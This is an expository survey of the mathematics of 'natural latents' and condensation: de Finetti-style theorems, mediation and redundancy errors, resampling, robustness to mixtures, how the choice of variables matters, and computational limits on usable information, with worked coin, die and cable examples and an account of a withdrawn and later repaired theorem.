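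A hospital's hidden distribution still mixes facts about its patients with facts about its doctors. *Causal de Finetti* (Guo, Tóth et al., 2022) gives a condition that separates them. Suppose we record each patient's symptom and the doctor's diagnosis, and these pairs are exchangeable. Suppose also that once we know the earlier patients' symptoms, the next patient's symptom gives no further information about the earlier diagnoses. Then there are two statistically independent parameters, one that determines how common each symptom is and another that determines how likely each diagnosis is given a symptom.

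The condition would fail if hospitals with sicker patients also had more cautious doctors. A severe symptom in another patient would then be evidence that the hospital has sicker patients and more cautious doctors, which would change the diagnoses we expect for the earlier patients.

Under suitable assumptions, we can also infer the direction of cause and effect from data from enough hospitals. If we try to explain the symptoms by the diagnoses, the frequency of each diagnosis and the chance of each symptom given a diagnosis each depend on both the patients and the doctors, so these two parameters will usually depend on each other. We can't infer the direction from independent data from a single unchanging distribution without further assumptions, because the parameters never vary. Guo and colleagues proved their theorem for variables with finitely many values and only conjectured that it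 holds for continuous ones. Their method also can't distinguish between explanations that involve unobserved common causes.

### Parts that can't trade places

De Finetti's theorem proves that a parameter exists, but the parameter may be too large to serve as a concept. For a coin it is one number, but for a measurement such as height it is an entire curve, which may take infinitely many numbers to describe. Photographs picked at random from an endless collection are also exchangeable, and their hidden distribution includes every regularity in the collection, from the shapes of cats to the faults of particular cameras. The theorem gives no way to divide this distribution into separate concepts. Guo and colleagues divide theirs, but only between variables that somebody has already chosen, such as symptoms and diagnoses. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation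 Learning* (2024) addresses the harder problem of recovering the variables themselves, and again relies on exchangeable data whose distribution varies.

The parts of most objects are not exchangeable. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words but have different probabilities. In a gear, atoms on opposite sides of the axle move in opposite directions. We could correct for this by measuring each atom's motion around the axle, but each atom still influences its neighbours more than it influences distant atoms.

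The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *De Finetti theorem* notes that a unique mixture exists for many kinds of symmetry, but that independence within each component seems to hold only for symmetry under reordering. In the ergodic decomposition, for example, successive values within a component can depend on each other.

A reader raised a related question with Wentworth in an online discussion of *natural latents*. A latent is natural if, exactly or approximately, the observed variables are independent given the latent and we can recover it even when some of the variables are missing. The reader observed that in all of Wentworth's examples, the variables were independent and identically distributed given the latent, and asked for an interesting exception. The reader also wondered whether the literature on de Finetti's theorem might help, but doubted it, because the theorem derives conditional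 independence from symmetry, whereas Wentworth wanted to derive one conditional independence from another.

Wentworth replied that the variables had to be independent and identically distributed by definition, but that this was of little use without the second condition. The reader objected that the definition requires only independence, and suggested two coins whose biases differ but determine each other, and Wentworth agreed.

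Suppose the first coin lands heads with probability p and the second with probability p², and we flip each a thousand times. The two batches are independent given p, and we can estimate p from either one, but we can't swap the batches without changing their joint probability. The flips of each coin are still exchangeable among themselves, so a form of partial exchangeability covers this case. We have no such symmetry to rely on for a gear, so we have to check directly whether its rotation speed satisfies the two conditions.

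## Can surviving information be translated between two agents' models?

Wentworth and Lorell turn the two conditions for a natural latent into precise tests. The tests apply to a latent for two or more observed variables, such as two batches of die rolls or two distant patches of a gear.

A natural latent passes two tests. A latent passes the *mediation* test if the variables are independent once we know the latent. For two batches of die rolls, the die's bias passes this test. So does a complete record of the first batch, because someone who has that record learns nothing more about the second batch by looking at the first. A latent passes the *redundancy* test if we can compute it from each variable alone, which is trivially true of a constant. Mediation therefore excludes latents that contain too little information, and redundancy excludes those that contain too much.

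Real latents usually satisfy the mediation and redundancy conditions only approximately, so we measure the errors in bits. For two variables, the mediation error is the mutual information between them given the latent. The redundancy error is the entropy of the latent given one of the variables.

### Why a mediator determines whatever is redundant

Suppose Λ mediates between X and Y, and we can compute R from X alone and also from Y alone. Once we know Λ, X and Y are independent, so the R we compute from X is independent of the R we compute from Y. But these are the same R, so R is independent of itself. As in Kolmogorov's zero-one law, each value of R then has probability 0 or 1, so anyone who knows Λ also knows R.

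The approximate version is

H(R given Λ) ≤ mediation error of Λ + H(R given X) + H(R given Y),

where H is entropy. To see why, suppose we know Λ and then look at X. Afterwards, our uncertainty about R is at most H(R given X), so we only need to limit how much X told us about R. X can't tell us more about R than it tells us about R and Y together. It tells us about Y only as much as the mediation error, and once we know Y, there are at most H(R given Y) bits left to learn about R. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* reaches the same bound with diagrams.

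A natural latent is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it. It is also the largest redundant latent, because it determines every other redundant latent. If two latents are both natural, each determines the other, so they contain the same information.

### What Alice can guarantee

Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of X and Y, and each has a latent that mediates between X and Y. Alice wants to be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever his latent is. If hers is natural, the theorem guarantees this.

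Wentworth and Lorell also proved that Alice's latent must be redundant if it is a function of every latent Bob might use. Bob could use X as his latent, since X trivially mediates between X and Y, or he could use Y. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X and also a function of Y, which makes it redundant.

This applies to Bob's tally of how many times each face came up in the first batch of rolls. Given the tally, the order of those rolls gives no further information about the second batch, so the tally mediates between the batches. It therefore determines any fact about the die that Alice could compute from either batch alone.

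Both arguments also work for more than two variables, where they link translation to resampling. If a feature survives one-at-a-time resampling, we can compute it with any single variable missing. Given a latent that makes all the variables independent, we can then drop the variables one after another, as we did with exchangeable flips, until none are left, so the latent determines the feature. Conversely, Bob could use all the variables but one as his latent, which makes the variables independent because only one remains uncertain. A feature that every such latent determines must therefore be computable with any single variable missing, so it survives resampling.

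The information that survives resampling is thus exactly the information about the variables that Alice can be sure Bob's latents contain. This is the strongest result in favour of Wentworth's proposal, but it doesn't show that the information is a concept. The result also holds for the digits of a payment card number, since any latent that makes the digits independent has to determine all of them.

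The guarantee also requires that Bob's latent account for all the dependence between the variables, and that he and Alice divide the world into the same variables. Even then, the theorem proves only that a translation exists. If Bob's latent were an encrypted copy of the first batch of rolls, it would determine Alice's latent, but she might never find out how to translate it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

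### Two batches of a thousand flips

Wentworth and Lorell test the approximate theorem on an example in which Carol flips a bent coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Before flipping, she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. R is whether at least half of the first 1,000 flips landed heads. The bias is an exact mediator, so by the theorem it should nearly determine R.

The first batch determines R exactly. The second batch nearly always gives the same answer unless the coin is close to fair. On average, it leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about R. Wentworth and Lorell's general bound counts the larger redundancy error twice, which gives about 0.12 bits. If we count each batch's own error instead, the bound is 0 + 0 + 0.058 = 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty about R given the bias, calculated directly, is about 0.041 bits.

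R is nearly redundant, but it isn't a natural latent. It accounts for only 0.94 of the roughly 3.9 bits of mutual information between the two batches, so the mediation error is about 2.9 bits. R is the same whether the first batch has 510 heads or 900, but we expect far more heads in the second batch if the first has 900.

The exact bias has the opposite problem. It explains everything the batches share, but no finite batch reveals all its decimal places. We can get closer to a natural latent by rounding the bias. Finer rounding explains more of what the batches share, but makes it harder to get the same rounded value from each batch. Larger batches help with both. Wentworth and Lorell advise treating 1,000 die rolls as two batches of 500 instead of 1,000 separate variables, because a single roll gives very little information about the bias.

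### Three measures of what two variables share

The common part of two variables is the most information that we can compute from either one alone, and it always survives resampling. It is therefore the only candidate for an exact natural latent, apart from relabelling and irrelevant noise. But it is a natural latent only if it also mediates between the two variables, meaning that they are independent given it.

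In 1975, Aaron Wyner defined a measure of shared information, now called *Wyner's common information*, as the least information about X and Y that any mediator can contain. *Learning with Succinct Common Representation Based on Wyner's Common Information* (2019) describes it as the fundamental limit on how succinct a common representation can be.

The common part never contains more than the mutual information, and a mediator never contains less. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) points out that an exact natural latent exists only when all three measures are equal. Here they are for some earlier examples, in bits:

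| Pair of variables | Common part | Mutual information | Wyner's common information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin and perfect note | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin and note with 10% errors | 0 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Bell-curve measurements with correlation 0.99 | 0 | 2.8 | 3.8 |

The explanation of the faulty note that uses the least information is a hidden fair coin that the visible coin and the note each copy independently, with an error rate of about 5.3%. The two copies then disagree 10% of the time, as they should. The hidden coin contains 0.87 bits of information about the pair, although the visible coin and the note share only 0.53. Fully explaining a correlation usually takes more bits than the correlated variables share.

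### The cost of an imperfect copy

Exact natural latents disappear as soon as we add noise, so we need to know how good approximate ones can be. It helps to relax the redundancy condition, which has so far required each variable to determine the latent. A looser version requires only that, once we know one variable, the other adds no information about the latent. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent *deterministic* if it meets the strict condition and *stochastic* if it meets the looser one.

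A latent that includes irrelevant noise can pass the looser test but fail the strict one. Suppose a latent consists of a coin's result and a random lottery number. It fails the strict test because we can't work out the lottery number from a perfect note of the coin's result, so the note doesn't determine the latent. It passes the looser test because the coin contains no information about the number either, so once we have read the note, looking at the coin gives us no more information about the latent.

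With the looser definition, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) derives a rule that holds for any two variables and any latent:

sum of the two redundancy errors = information in the latent about the variables − mutual information + mediation error.

If the latent is an exact mediator, the last term is zero, and the first is at least Wyner's common information. The two redundancy errors must then add up to at least Wyner's common information minus the mutual information. For the faulty note, this minimum is about 0.34 bits. For two bell-curve measurements, it rises towards 1 bit, an average of half a bit per error, as their correlation approaches 1. If the measurements become identical, the minimum suddenly falls to zero, because either one can serve as the latent.

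Long batches of rolls of the same die show where the half bit comes from. Suppose Alice and Bob each see one batch, and the latent is a number such as the chance of a six. Adding Bob's batch to Alice's doubles her data, which halves the variance of her estimate. This gives her half a bit of information, however long the batches are.

We can reduce the redundancy errors by leaving some of the dependence unexplained. For normally distributed measurements, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* works out the whole trade-off, using earlier work by Erixhen Sula and Michael Gastpar. Even when the two measurements are almost identical, with a correlation close to 1, no latent keeps all three errors below about 0.2 bits.

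This result rules out perfect agreement about continuous quantities, but it allows agreement precise enough for almost any purpose. As the correlation approaches 1, the mutual information grows without limit, while the smallest possible error stays near a fifth of a bit. For example, Alice and Bob may both know the chance of a six to five decimal places and still disagree slightly about the sixth decimal place.

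### Computing a latent by resampling

These theorems help only if we already have a latent to test. Wentworth and Lorell found a way to construct one from the joint distribution alone, if there are at least three variables.

The method redraws every variable once, each time using the original values of the others. Suppose the variables are three batches of 500 rolls of the same die. To redraw the first batch, we estimate the bias from the second and third, draw a possible bias from that estimate and simulate 500 new rolls. We then put the original first batch back and redraw the second from the first and third. After we redraw the third batch in the same way, the three new batches together are the latent.

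In the repeated resampling we have used until now, each redraw uses the results of earlier ones. Here there is only one round, so we don't need to decide how long information must last. If a natural latent exists, each original batch contains its value plus some private noise. The redrawn batches keep the value, but their noise is independent of the noise in the originals.

Wentworth and Lorell proved that if any latent satisfies mediation and strong redundancy with small errors, the redrawn variables also satisfy them, with errors at most a fixed multiple as large. In a numerical test with normally distributed variables, they compared the redrawn variables with the parameter that had generated the data. The parameter had no mediation error and a strong redundancy error of 2.139 bits. The redrawn variables did about as well without using the parameter, with errors of 0.001 and 2.131 bits.

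An error of more than 2 bits is large, and because the construction is nearly as good as any other, this error limits how well any latent could do. In this example, the theorem rules out any latent whose errors are all below about 0.13 bits. With weak redundancy, where we may use all the variables but one, the redrawn variables had an error of only 0.03 bits. The parameter was hard to estimate from a single variable but easy to estimate from the others together.

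### From stochastic latents to deterministic ones

The redrawn batches contain a lot of random detail, so they form a stochastic latent. For communication, a deterministic latent that Alice and Bob can each approximately determine from their own data would be better. In the exact case, we can always get one by keeping only the common part. In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that something similar works in the approximate case.

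They soon believed they had found one themselves. Its first step was a theorem that Wentworth and Lorell (2025) announced that August in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. Here we redraw the latent instead of the data. Suppose both redundancy errors of a stochastic latent are at most ε. We erase the latent and redraw it from its distribution given Y alone. Once Y is known, X gives no further information about the new latent, so one redundancy error is exactly zero. According to the theorem, the other is at most 9ε.

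The errors in this theorem are *KL divergences*, another name for the relative entropy that appeared in the finite versions of de Finetti's theorem. KL divergence is awkward to work with because it doesn't behave like a distance. Even if A is close to B and B is close to C, A can be very far from C. Wentworth and Lorell tried to avoid this problem in three steps.

1. Replace the latent with a blank most of the time. This shrinks all the errors by the same factor, so it seems enough to prove the theorem for tiny errors.
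2. When two distributions are very close, the KL divergence is approximately twice the squared distance between the square roots of their probabilities, and this is an ordinary geometric distance.
3. Get from the first distribution to the last in three hops, each of length at most √(ε/2). The whole journey is at most three times as long, and squaring the 3 gives the 9.

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood spent about 20 hours working through the proof, hoping to improve the bound, before they found that its first two steps are incompatible. The approximation in the second step requires the ratio of the two probabilities to be close to 1, but adding blanks shrinks both probabilities without changing their ratio. For example, probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 may shrink to 0.0002 and 0.0001, which differ by very little, but the first is still twice the second.

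The theorem was also false. Gillen and Harwood found a distribution for which the new error was more than 10 times the larger of the original errors, and further work with Lorell produced examples in which the ratio grows without limit. Wentworth and Lorell withdrew the claim that every approximate stochastic latent gives a deterministic one. This did not affect their translation theorems, because those assume the strict form of redundancy.

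In October 2025, Lorell rescued the redrawing step by changing how he measured errors. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares each of two distributions with the average of both, and takes the mean of the two KL divergences. It never exceeds 1 bit, and its square root is a true distance, so we can add up hops without any approximation. Let a and b be the original redundancy errors for X and Y, and let m be the mediation error. If we redraw the latent given X, the error a becomes zero and the others satisfy

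new b ≤ (2√a + √b)²,

new m ≤ (2√a + √m)².

If all the original errors equal ε, both bounds are 9ε. The old constant was therefore correct for a different measure of error, and the new theorem covers mediation as well as redundancy. Lorell was not sure the theory should switch to this measure, because KL divergence has a clearer meaning and most of the earlier results use it.

The original conjecture, which measures errors in KL divergence, remained open until August 2026, when Lorell proved it after about a month of work with language models. The models helped write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Another researcher had already written the conjecture in Lean independently, and confirmed that the proof covers that version too.

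The theorem applies to any two variables with finitely many values. For any stochastic latent, there is a deterministic latent whose total error is at most 1,771 times the sum of the stochastic latent's three errors. Other contributors soon reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96. A further Lean proof showed that it can't be lower than about 1.95. Another contributor proved a version for any number of variables, with a constant that depends on how many there are. This version covers strong redundancy, weak redundancy and everything in between.

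The true constant may be close to 2. Gillen and Harwood searched for bad cases with two-valued variables and found the largest gap, a factor of 1.82, in a case much like our coin and faulty note. If the note is wrong 11% of the time, the errors total 0.275 bits for the best stochastic latent they found and 0.5 bits for the best deterministic one. The best deterministic latent is either a constant or a copy of the coin, which are about equally good.

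A constant or a copy can always serve as the latent, so the theorem is useful only when it guarantees something better. For the 11% note, even with the improved constant of 96, that would require a stochastic latent whose errors total less than about 0.005 bits, and none exists. With a constant of 2, the theorem would be useful for many more noisy variables.

The theorem limits the total error but not each error separately. Suppose a stochastic latent reveals the coin 1% of the time and is otherwise blank. It explains 1% of the dependence between the coin and the note, and has only 1% of the redundancy error of a full copy. A deterministic latent that isn't constant has at least as much redundancy error as a full copy, so matching the stochastic latent's small gain in mediation requires at least 100 times its redundancy error.

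### Nearly identical predictions

So far, Alice and Bob have agreed exactly on the probabilities of everything they observe, but real agents never do. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that the theory can fail badly when they don't.

Suppose someone sends a million random bits through a cable. X goes in and Y comes out. If the cable works, Y equals X. If it is broken, Y is a million unrelated random bits. Alice is almost certain the cable works and Bob is almost certain it is broken, but each allows a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in 10¹⁵, that the other is right. The KL divergence between their predictions is then about 50 bits in either direction, which is small compared with the millions of bits in the data.

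Alice can use the message X as her latent. It mediates exactly between X and Y, and we can recover it from X and almost always from Y, so by her probabilities its largest error is about a billionth of a bit. Bob can use a constant, since he expects X and Y to be unrelated, and his largest error is about the same. Both latents are very nearly natural, but Alice's contains a million bits and Bob's contains none. If we make the message longer and the doubt smaller, the gap between the latents grows exponentially relative to the gap between the predictions.

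Whether Alice and Bob make nearly identical predictions depends on how we measure the difference. A single transmission would settle their disagreement with odds of about 2⁵⁰ to 1. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between their predictions is almost 1 bit, the maximum, so the example poses no problem under that measure. The post discusses changing the measure for this reason, but KL divergence better suits the hoped-for connection between natural latents and thermodynamics.

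There is also a latent that works for both agents. It equals the message if X and Y match, and "broken" if they don't. All its errors are below 10⁻¹³ bits under both Alice's and Bob's probabilities. Alice expects it to contain a message and Bob expects it to be "broken", but they agree on what each value means. However, the definition also accepts Alice's simpler latent, which works only if she is right about the cable.

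Computing the latents by resampling has a similar effect. In the cable example, Alice's and Bob's redrawn latents still contain very different amounts of information, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about X and Y. A later addition to the post proves a general bound on the disagreement between latents constructed this way. The bound gets worse as the number of variables grows, and the post calls it mediocre. Another suggestion was to assume that the environment has one true distribution and both agents look for latents that are natural under it.

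Some readers doubted that the theory needed fixing. One pointed out that a single decisive experiment can change how neuroscientists divide up the brain, even though the paper reporting it contains very little information compared with a brain. Another expected such sudden changes, like phase changes in a physical system, and would be content if they were rare. A third argued that people in Alice's position don't blend two incompatible theories into one set of concepts. They keep both sets and work out which one applies, which is the role of the latent with the value "broken".

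These replies make the example less worrying, but they don't prove the missing theorem. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their guarantee still isn't robust when the two agents' predictions agree only approximately. They think a version of natural latents based on Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which uses computer programs as hypotheses, partly avoids the problem.

One theorem shows when a latent carries over from a mixture to its parts. The colour of a car may be a natural latent for patches of the car, and the colour of a marker pen for patches of the pen. The theorem came from asking what makes redness the same concept in both. Suppose a latent is natural for a mixture of car and pen observations. If changing the proportions slightly leaves the mediation error unchanged, to a first approximation, the same latent is also approximately natural for cars alone and for pens alone.

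The redundancy half of the theorem doesn't need that condition. The mixture's redundancy error is at least the weighted average of the errors for cars and for pens, so if a fifth of the observations are of pens, the error for pens is at most five times the error for the mixture. This bound is useless when the proportions are very unequal. In Alice's model, the broken cable has a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰, so the bound multiplies her error of a billionth of a bit by 2⁵⁰ and allows an error of a million bits. Her latent has exactly that error if the cable is broken, because the output then reveals nothing about the message.

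Varying the proportions of a mixture is a practical way to separate concepts. In a collection that is 99% cars and 1% apples, a latent that mostly describes cars can look natural, because the apples hardly affect the errors. If we gradually increase the share of apples, that latent stops being natural, while one for colour can stay natural throughout.

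## Does the answer depend on how the world is divided into variables?

The guarantee that Bob's latents contain Alice's concept assumes that both agents divide the world into the same variables. An example with a single coin flip shows how much the guarantee depends on this assumption.

Suppose the result b appears in two variables, so the state of the world is (b, b). As with the coin and its perfect note, one bit survives forever. Now replace the second variable with a record of whether the two copies differ. They never do, so the state becomes (b, 0). Either description can be converted into the other without loss. But if we erase the first variable in the new description, we can't recover its value from the 0, so the bit is lost in one redraw.

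Recoding can also create information that survives resampling. Two independent coin flips and a constant, (a, b, 0), conserve no information. If we replace the constant with a + b, counting 1 + 1 as 0, the three bits always have an even sum and conserve both flips.

We can't say what information survives resampling until we specify how the world is divided into variables. In any finite discrete system, none of the information survives if we store the complete state in one variable and make the others constant, but all of it survives if we store a complete copy of the state in each of two variables.

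If we relabel each variable separately, the same information survives for just as long, because we can still answer the same questions with any one variable missing. Merging two variables can only reduce what survives, because each redraw then erases more, and splitting a variable can only add to it. Recodings that mix variables are the ones that cause problems.

### Patches of space

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner raised this problem in a 2023 critique of Wentworth's research. They imagined two particles on a line that are always on the same side of the origin. Either particle's position reveals the side, so that one bit survives resampling. But physicists also describe such pairs by their centre of mass and the distance between them. If the two sides are equally likely and mirror each other, the distance gives no information about the side. Redrawing the centre of mass then puts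 the pair on either side with equal probability, so the bit is lost.

The magnet's majority direction is just as fragile. We can describe a finite magnet by the boundaries between its up and down regions, plus the direction of one corner site. Given the boundaries, the corner is equally likely to point up or down, and changing it reverses every site. Below the critical temperature, the majority direction survives for an exponentially long time if we redraw single sites, but in this description we lose it the first time we redraw the corner.

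Wentworth replied that the local structure of the universe gives a strongly preferred way to divide it. He argued that it makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of five distant patches of space, because nothing in an agent's sensory input does so. The corner-and-boundaries description fails for the same reason, since one of its variables controls sites everywhere. We can still choose how to describe each patch, which is the harmless kind of recoding.

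A physicist who studies how quantum systems come to behave classically described a similar problem. Several researchers in that field have adopted much the same solution. They require their definitions to give the same answer however we describe the inside of each patch of space, but the answer can change if the description mixes patches.

Wentworth's suggestion of redrawing small groups of variables together also helps. It works for the single coin flip because redrawing both variables at once conserves nothing in either description. More generally, if a recoding mixes variables only within fixed blocks, and we always redraw whole blocks, each block acts as a single variable and the recoding doesn't change what information is conserved.

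The critics doubted that this was enough if we can redraw any group of a given size. Suppose four variables each hold a copy of the same bit, (b, b, b, b), and we redraw any three at a time. The remaining copy preserves the bit. If we recode the first two variables as before, we get (b, 0, b, b), and redrawing the three variables that contain b erases the bit, although the recoding mixed only two variables.

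They also worried that many small recodings can add up to a large one. For example, we can start at the right-hand end of a row of a thousand copies of b and replace each copy with a record of whether it differs from its left neighbour. Each step involves only two neighbours, but we finish with one b and 999 zeros. Because a series of local changes can produce almost any description, locality has to be a condition on the final one.

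Even then, we have to choose the size of the patches. If one patch contains the whole gear, its speed is present in only one place. For a text, it isn't clear what should count as a patch. Jan Kirchner's essay *Elementary Condensation* (2026) looked for concepts that carry information about several positions in a text at once. In the first eight words of children's stories, it found one that picks out "once upon a time there was a". In 12-token windows cut at random from web pages, it found nothing that saved more than about 0.1 bits. Web pages surely contain shared concepts, but those concepts don't appear at consistent positions in random windows. Kirchner suggests using phrases and clauses as the variables instead, but identifying them already requires some understanding of the language.

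Nate Soares raised a related worry in his own review. If we define the concept of a window by what we could infer about one window from all the others, we seem to need the concept already to pick out the windows. He wasn't sure whether this circularity was fatal. Using patches of space as the variables avoids some of it, since a patch can contain graphite inside wood whether or not the observer has a concept of a pencil.

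Soares found Wentworth's technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming". His main complaint was that the theorem about distant independence needs infinitely many variables, while a real category such as windows has only finitely many members, though he thought a repair was plausible. Wentworth and Lorell have since addressed much of that complaint with finite theorems on natural latents, but these theorems still assume that someone has already chosen the variables.

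### Whose probabilities?

Redrawing a variable requires a probability distribution, and different observers can have different ones. Lang and Martín Soto have both pressed Wentworth on whether the result depends on the observer. Soto did so in a 2024 conversation.

The answer can depend on how the world is divided into variables, even if nobody has made a mistake. Suppose one sheet of paper contains a thousand random bits and another contains the same bits encrypted with a random key of equal length. Someone who knows the key can work out either sheet from the other, so all thousand bits survive resampling, but for someone who doesn't know it, the sheets are independent and no information survives.

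Wentworth and Lorell's theorems avoid this by assuming that Alice and Bob make identical predictions. That may be reasonable for two agents who have studied the same environment for a long time, but it excludes agents who know different things.

Goals also matter because they affect which variables an agent tries to predict. The usual defence is that agents with different goals still need to predict similar things, since most details have no predictable effect far away. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but it can ignore the motion of each hair, as could most other animals nearby. A flea on the cat would have different priorities, so the argument supports a large overlap between agents' concepts, not a single shared list.

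### Information that nobody can extract

Two observers can agree on every probability and still be unable to find what they share. Chan, Lang and Jenner's example is a *one-way permutation*, a function that rearranges the strings of n bits. The output is easy to compute from any input string, but no feasible method recovers the input from the output. Cryptographers believe such functions exist, although nobody has proved it.

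Let X be a random n-bit string, and let Y be its image under an injective one-way function. Each determines the other, so all n bits survive resampling, and X is an exact natural latent. But someone who sees only Y has no feasible way to work out X. They can't carry out the resampling either, because redrawing X given Y means inverting the function.

If Alice has the seed, she can avoid the problem here by computing the seed's image and using that as her latent, which Bob can then read directly. In the theory, the seed and the image are the same latent with different labels, but only the image is useful to both agents.

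Even this workaround fails for the output of a *pseudorandom generator*, which stretches a short seed into a long string that no feasible test can distinguish from coin flips. In a standard construction from a one-way permutation, one part of the output determines the rest. If Alice sees that part and Bob sees the rest, everything Bob sees survives resampling. But they can't feasibly agree on even one random bit without communicating. If they could, we could tell the output from coin flips by checking whether their bits matched.

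For the zero-entropy process, we could exclude hidden information of this kind by limiting the observer's memory, but here we need to limit the observer's computation. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) proposes one way to do this. Part of the motivation was that an opponent's encrypted messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, but someone who can't decrypt the messages can't use that information.

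We first choose a family of predictors, such as all those that run fast enough. Let H(Y) be the lowest average surprise, in bits, that any predictor in the family can achieve for Y without seeing X, and let H(Y given X) be the lowest it can achieve after seeing X. Then

usable information from X to Y = H(Y) − H(Y given X).

If we allow every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If we restrict the predictors, the usable information that one variable gives about another can differ from what the second gives about the first. The seed gives us all n bits of its image, but the image gives us less than n bits about the seed. Processing can also increase usable information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the example of decrypting a text, which doesn't increase the text's mutual information with the message.

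Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proved that for predictors limited to polynomial time, the remaining uncertainty about the seed grows faster than the logarithm of n. The guarantee is this weak because a one-way permutation can reveal many bits of the seed. They also proved that no polynomial-time model that accurately predicts the image from the seed can satisfy Bayes' theorem. A limited observer's rules for redrawing the seed and the image may therefore not come from any single joint distribution, so we can no longer use the projection argument to work out what survives resampling.

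The same paper introduces *epiplexity*, which separates structure from apparent randomness. Among all the programs that can model the data within a time limit, we choose the one that minimises

length of the program + average length of the data when encoded using the program.

The first term is the epiplexity and the second the *time-bounded entropy*. When a pseudorandom generator stretches k bits to n, its output has only k bits of ordinary entropy. But for a polynomial-time observer, the time-bounded entropy is almost n and the epiplexity is almost constant. The output therefore looks like noise with nothing to learn, which is the right description for anyone without the seed.

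Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of cells that change according to simple local rules. They trained neural networks to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates and estimated the two quantities from the training runs. Rule 15 produced little randomness or structure, rule 30 produced randomness without structure, and rule 54 produced both.

Another experiment with rule 54 gives less support to the idea that very different minds share concepts. Networks with little computing power improved gradually, probably by learning which patterns move along the row and what happens when they collide. Above a certain amount of computing power, networks that worked through the intermediate rows suddenly did better, and the estimated structure fell sharply. These networks could probably simulate the rule directly and no longer needed the patterns. Finzi and colleagues think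 this drop is unusual, and expect more computing power to reveal more structure in most natural data.

These measures deal with encrypted information, but they don't replace a criterion for concepts. Epiplexity measures how much structure an observer can learn, but it doesn't identify which parts another observer would also learn. A payment card's check digit is easy to compute, so limiting the observer's computing power doesn't stop the card number from surviving resampling.

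### A latent for every subset

Many concepts apply to only some of the variables. One chapter of a book may be about whales, for example, while the whole book is in English. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, published in 2025, allows for this by assigning a latent to every subset of the variables. Most of these latents can be constant, but we must be able to reconstruct each variable from the latents whose subsets include it.

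Abram Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), compares the latents to notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook has a tag for every question it helps answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook tagged for any of them. The aim is to keep the total text fetched small for every combination of questions. If two answers depend on the same fact, it is best to write the fact once, in a notebook with both tags.

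Kirchner's essay gives a small example. A fair coin flip sets the topic to animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two equally likely words on that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". The first two words together contain 3 bits, one for the topic and one for each choice of word. If we store each word separately, we read 4 bits to recover these two words, because we read the topic twice. If we assign the topic to all three words and each choice to its own word, we read 3 bits. If we assign the topic only to the second and third words, we read 4 bits again, because the first word needs its own copy of the topic.

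The *conditioned score* makes this exact. To find the score for a set of variables A, we take every latent whose subset overlaps A and add up

H(latent given all the latents for larger subsets that contain its own).

The score can't be less than the entropy of the variables in A. A condensation is *perfect* if the score equals this entropy for every choice of A. Work in 2026 showed that the difference between the score and the entropy is always the sum of two parts. One is the uncertainty left about the relevant latents after we have seen the variables in A. The other is any dependence between those latents that the latents for larger subsets don't explain.

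Both parts must be zero in a perfect condensation. Each variable must therefore determine every latent whose subset includes it. Each latent must also be independent of the others, except those for smaller subsets, given the latents for the larger subsets that contain its own. Eisenstat proved that these conditions are both necessary and sufficient.

He also proved an agreement theorem. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation of the same variables. For any subset of the variables, Alice's latent for that subset, combined with her latents for all larger subsets containing it, has the same information as the corresponding combination in Bob's model. The individual latents need not match. In the example of the three words, Alice might record the first word as "cat", while Bob records only "the first of the two words on this topic". Alice's entry has 2 bits and Bob's has 1, but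 each contains the same information once combined with the topic. If the condensations are only approximate, the theorem still limits how much the two models can differ, although we may have to include some latents for nearby subsets.

### Clusters within groups

The gain over a single latent is clearer in an example with 36 points on a plane. The points form four clusters, and the clusters form two groups. Clusters in the same group have nearby centres. All four clusters have the same shape, either round or stretched along one of two diagonals.

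We could predict each point from all the earlier ones. This is perfectly efficient for a question about all 36 points, but a question about the last point alone requires the information about every point before it. We could instead generate the whole picture from one large latent, but then every question requires the whole latent. The conditioned score is much lower if we assign the shape to all the points, each group's centre to the points in that group, each cluster's centre to the points in that cluster, and the remaining noise to individual points.

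This condensation is not perfect, because one point gives only an estimate of its cluster's centre and little information about the shape. But it separates facts that resampling lumps together. If we redraw one point at a time, the others preserve a good deal of information about the shape and all the centres, but this doesn't show us how to divide that information into concepts. No single latent for all 36 points comes close to satisfying both mediation and strong redundancy. It would have to include every cluster's centre to make the points independent, but we can't work out the centre of one cluster from a point in another.

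Other results from 2026 connect the two theories. In an approximate condensation, the latents that apply to at least two variables in any chosen group together form an approximate natural latent for that group, with weak redundancy. If almost all the information that members of the group share belongs to latents that apply to the whole group, those latents form a natural latent with strong redundancy. Conversely, any such natural latent gives a condensation with at most twice the error. To construct it, we assign the latent to all the variables and each variable to itself. The theorem that two exact natural latents contain the same information is therefore a special case of Eisenstat's.

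### What the agents still have to agree on

Condensation handles the even-sum bits more sensibly than resampling does. No two of the bits have a common part, which leaves only latents for single bits. Recovering all three bits then takes 3 bits, although they contain only 2 bits of information. There is therefore no perfect condensation, and the even-sum rule does not qualify as a shared concept. But this also means that some systems have no good condensation, and the agreement theorem guarantees little about them.

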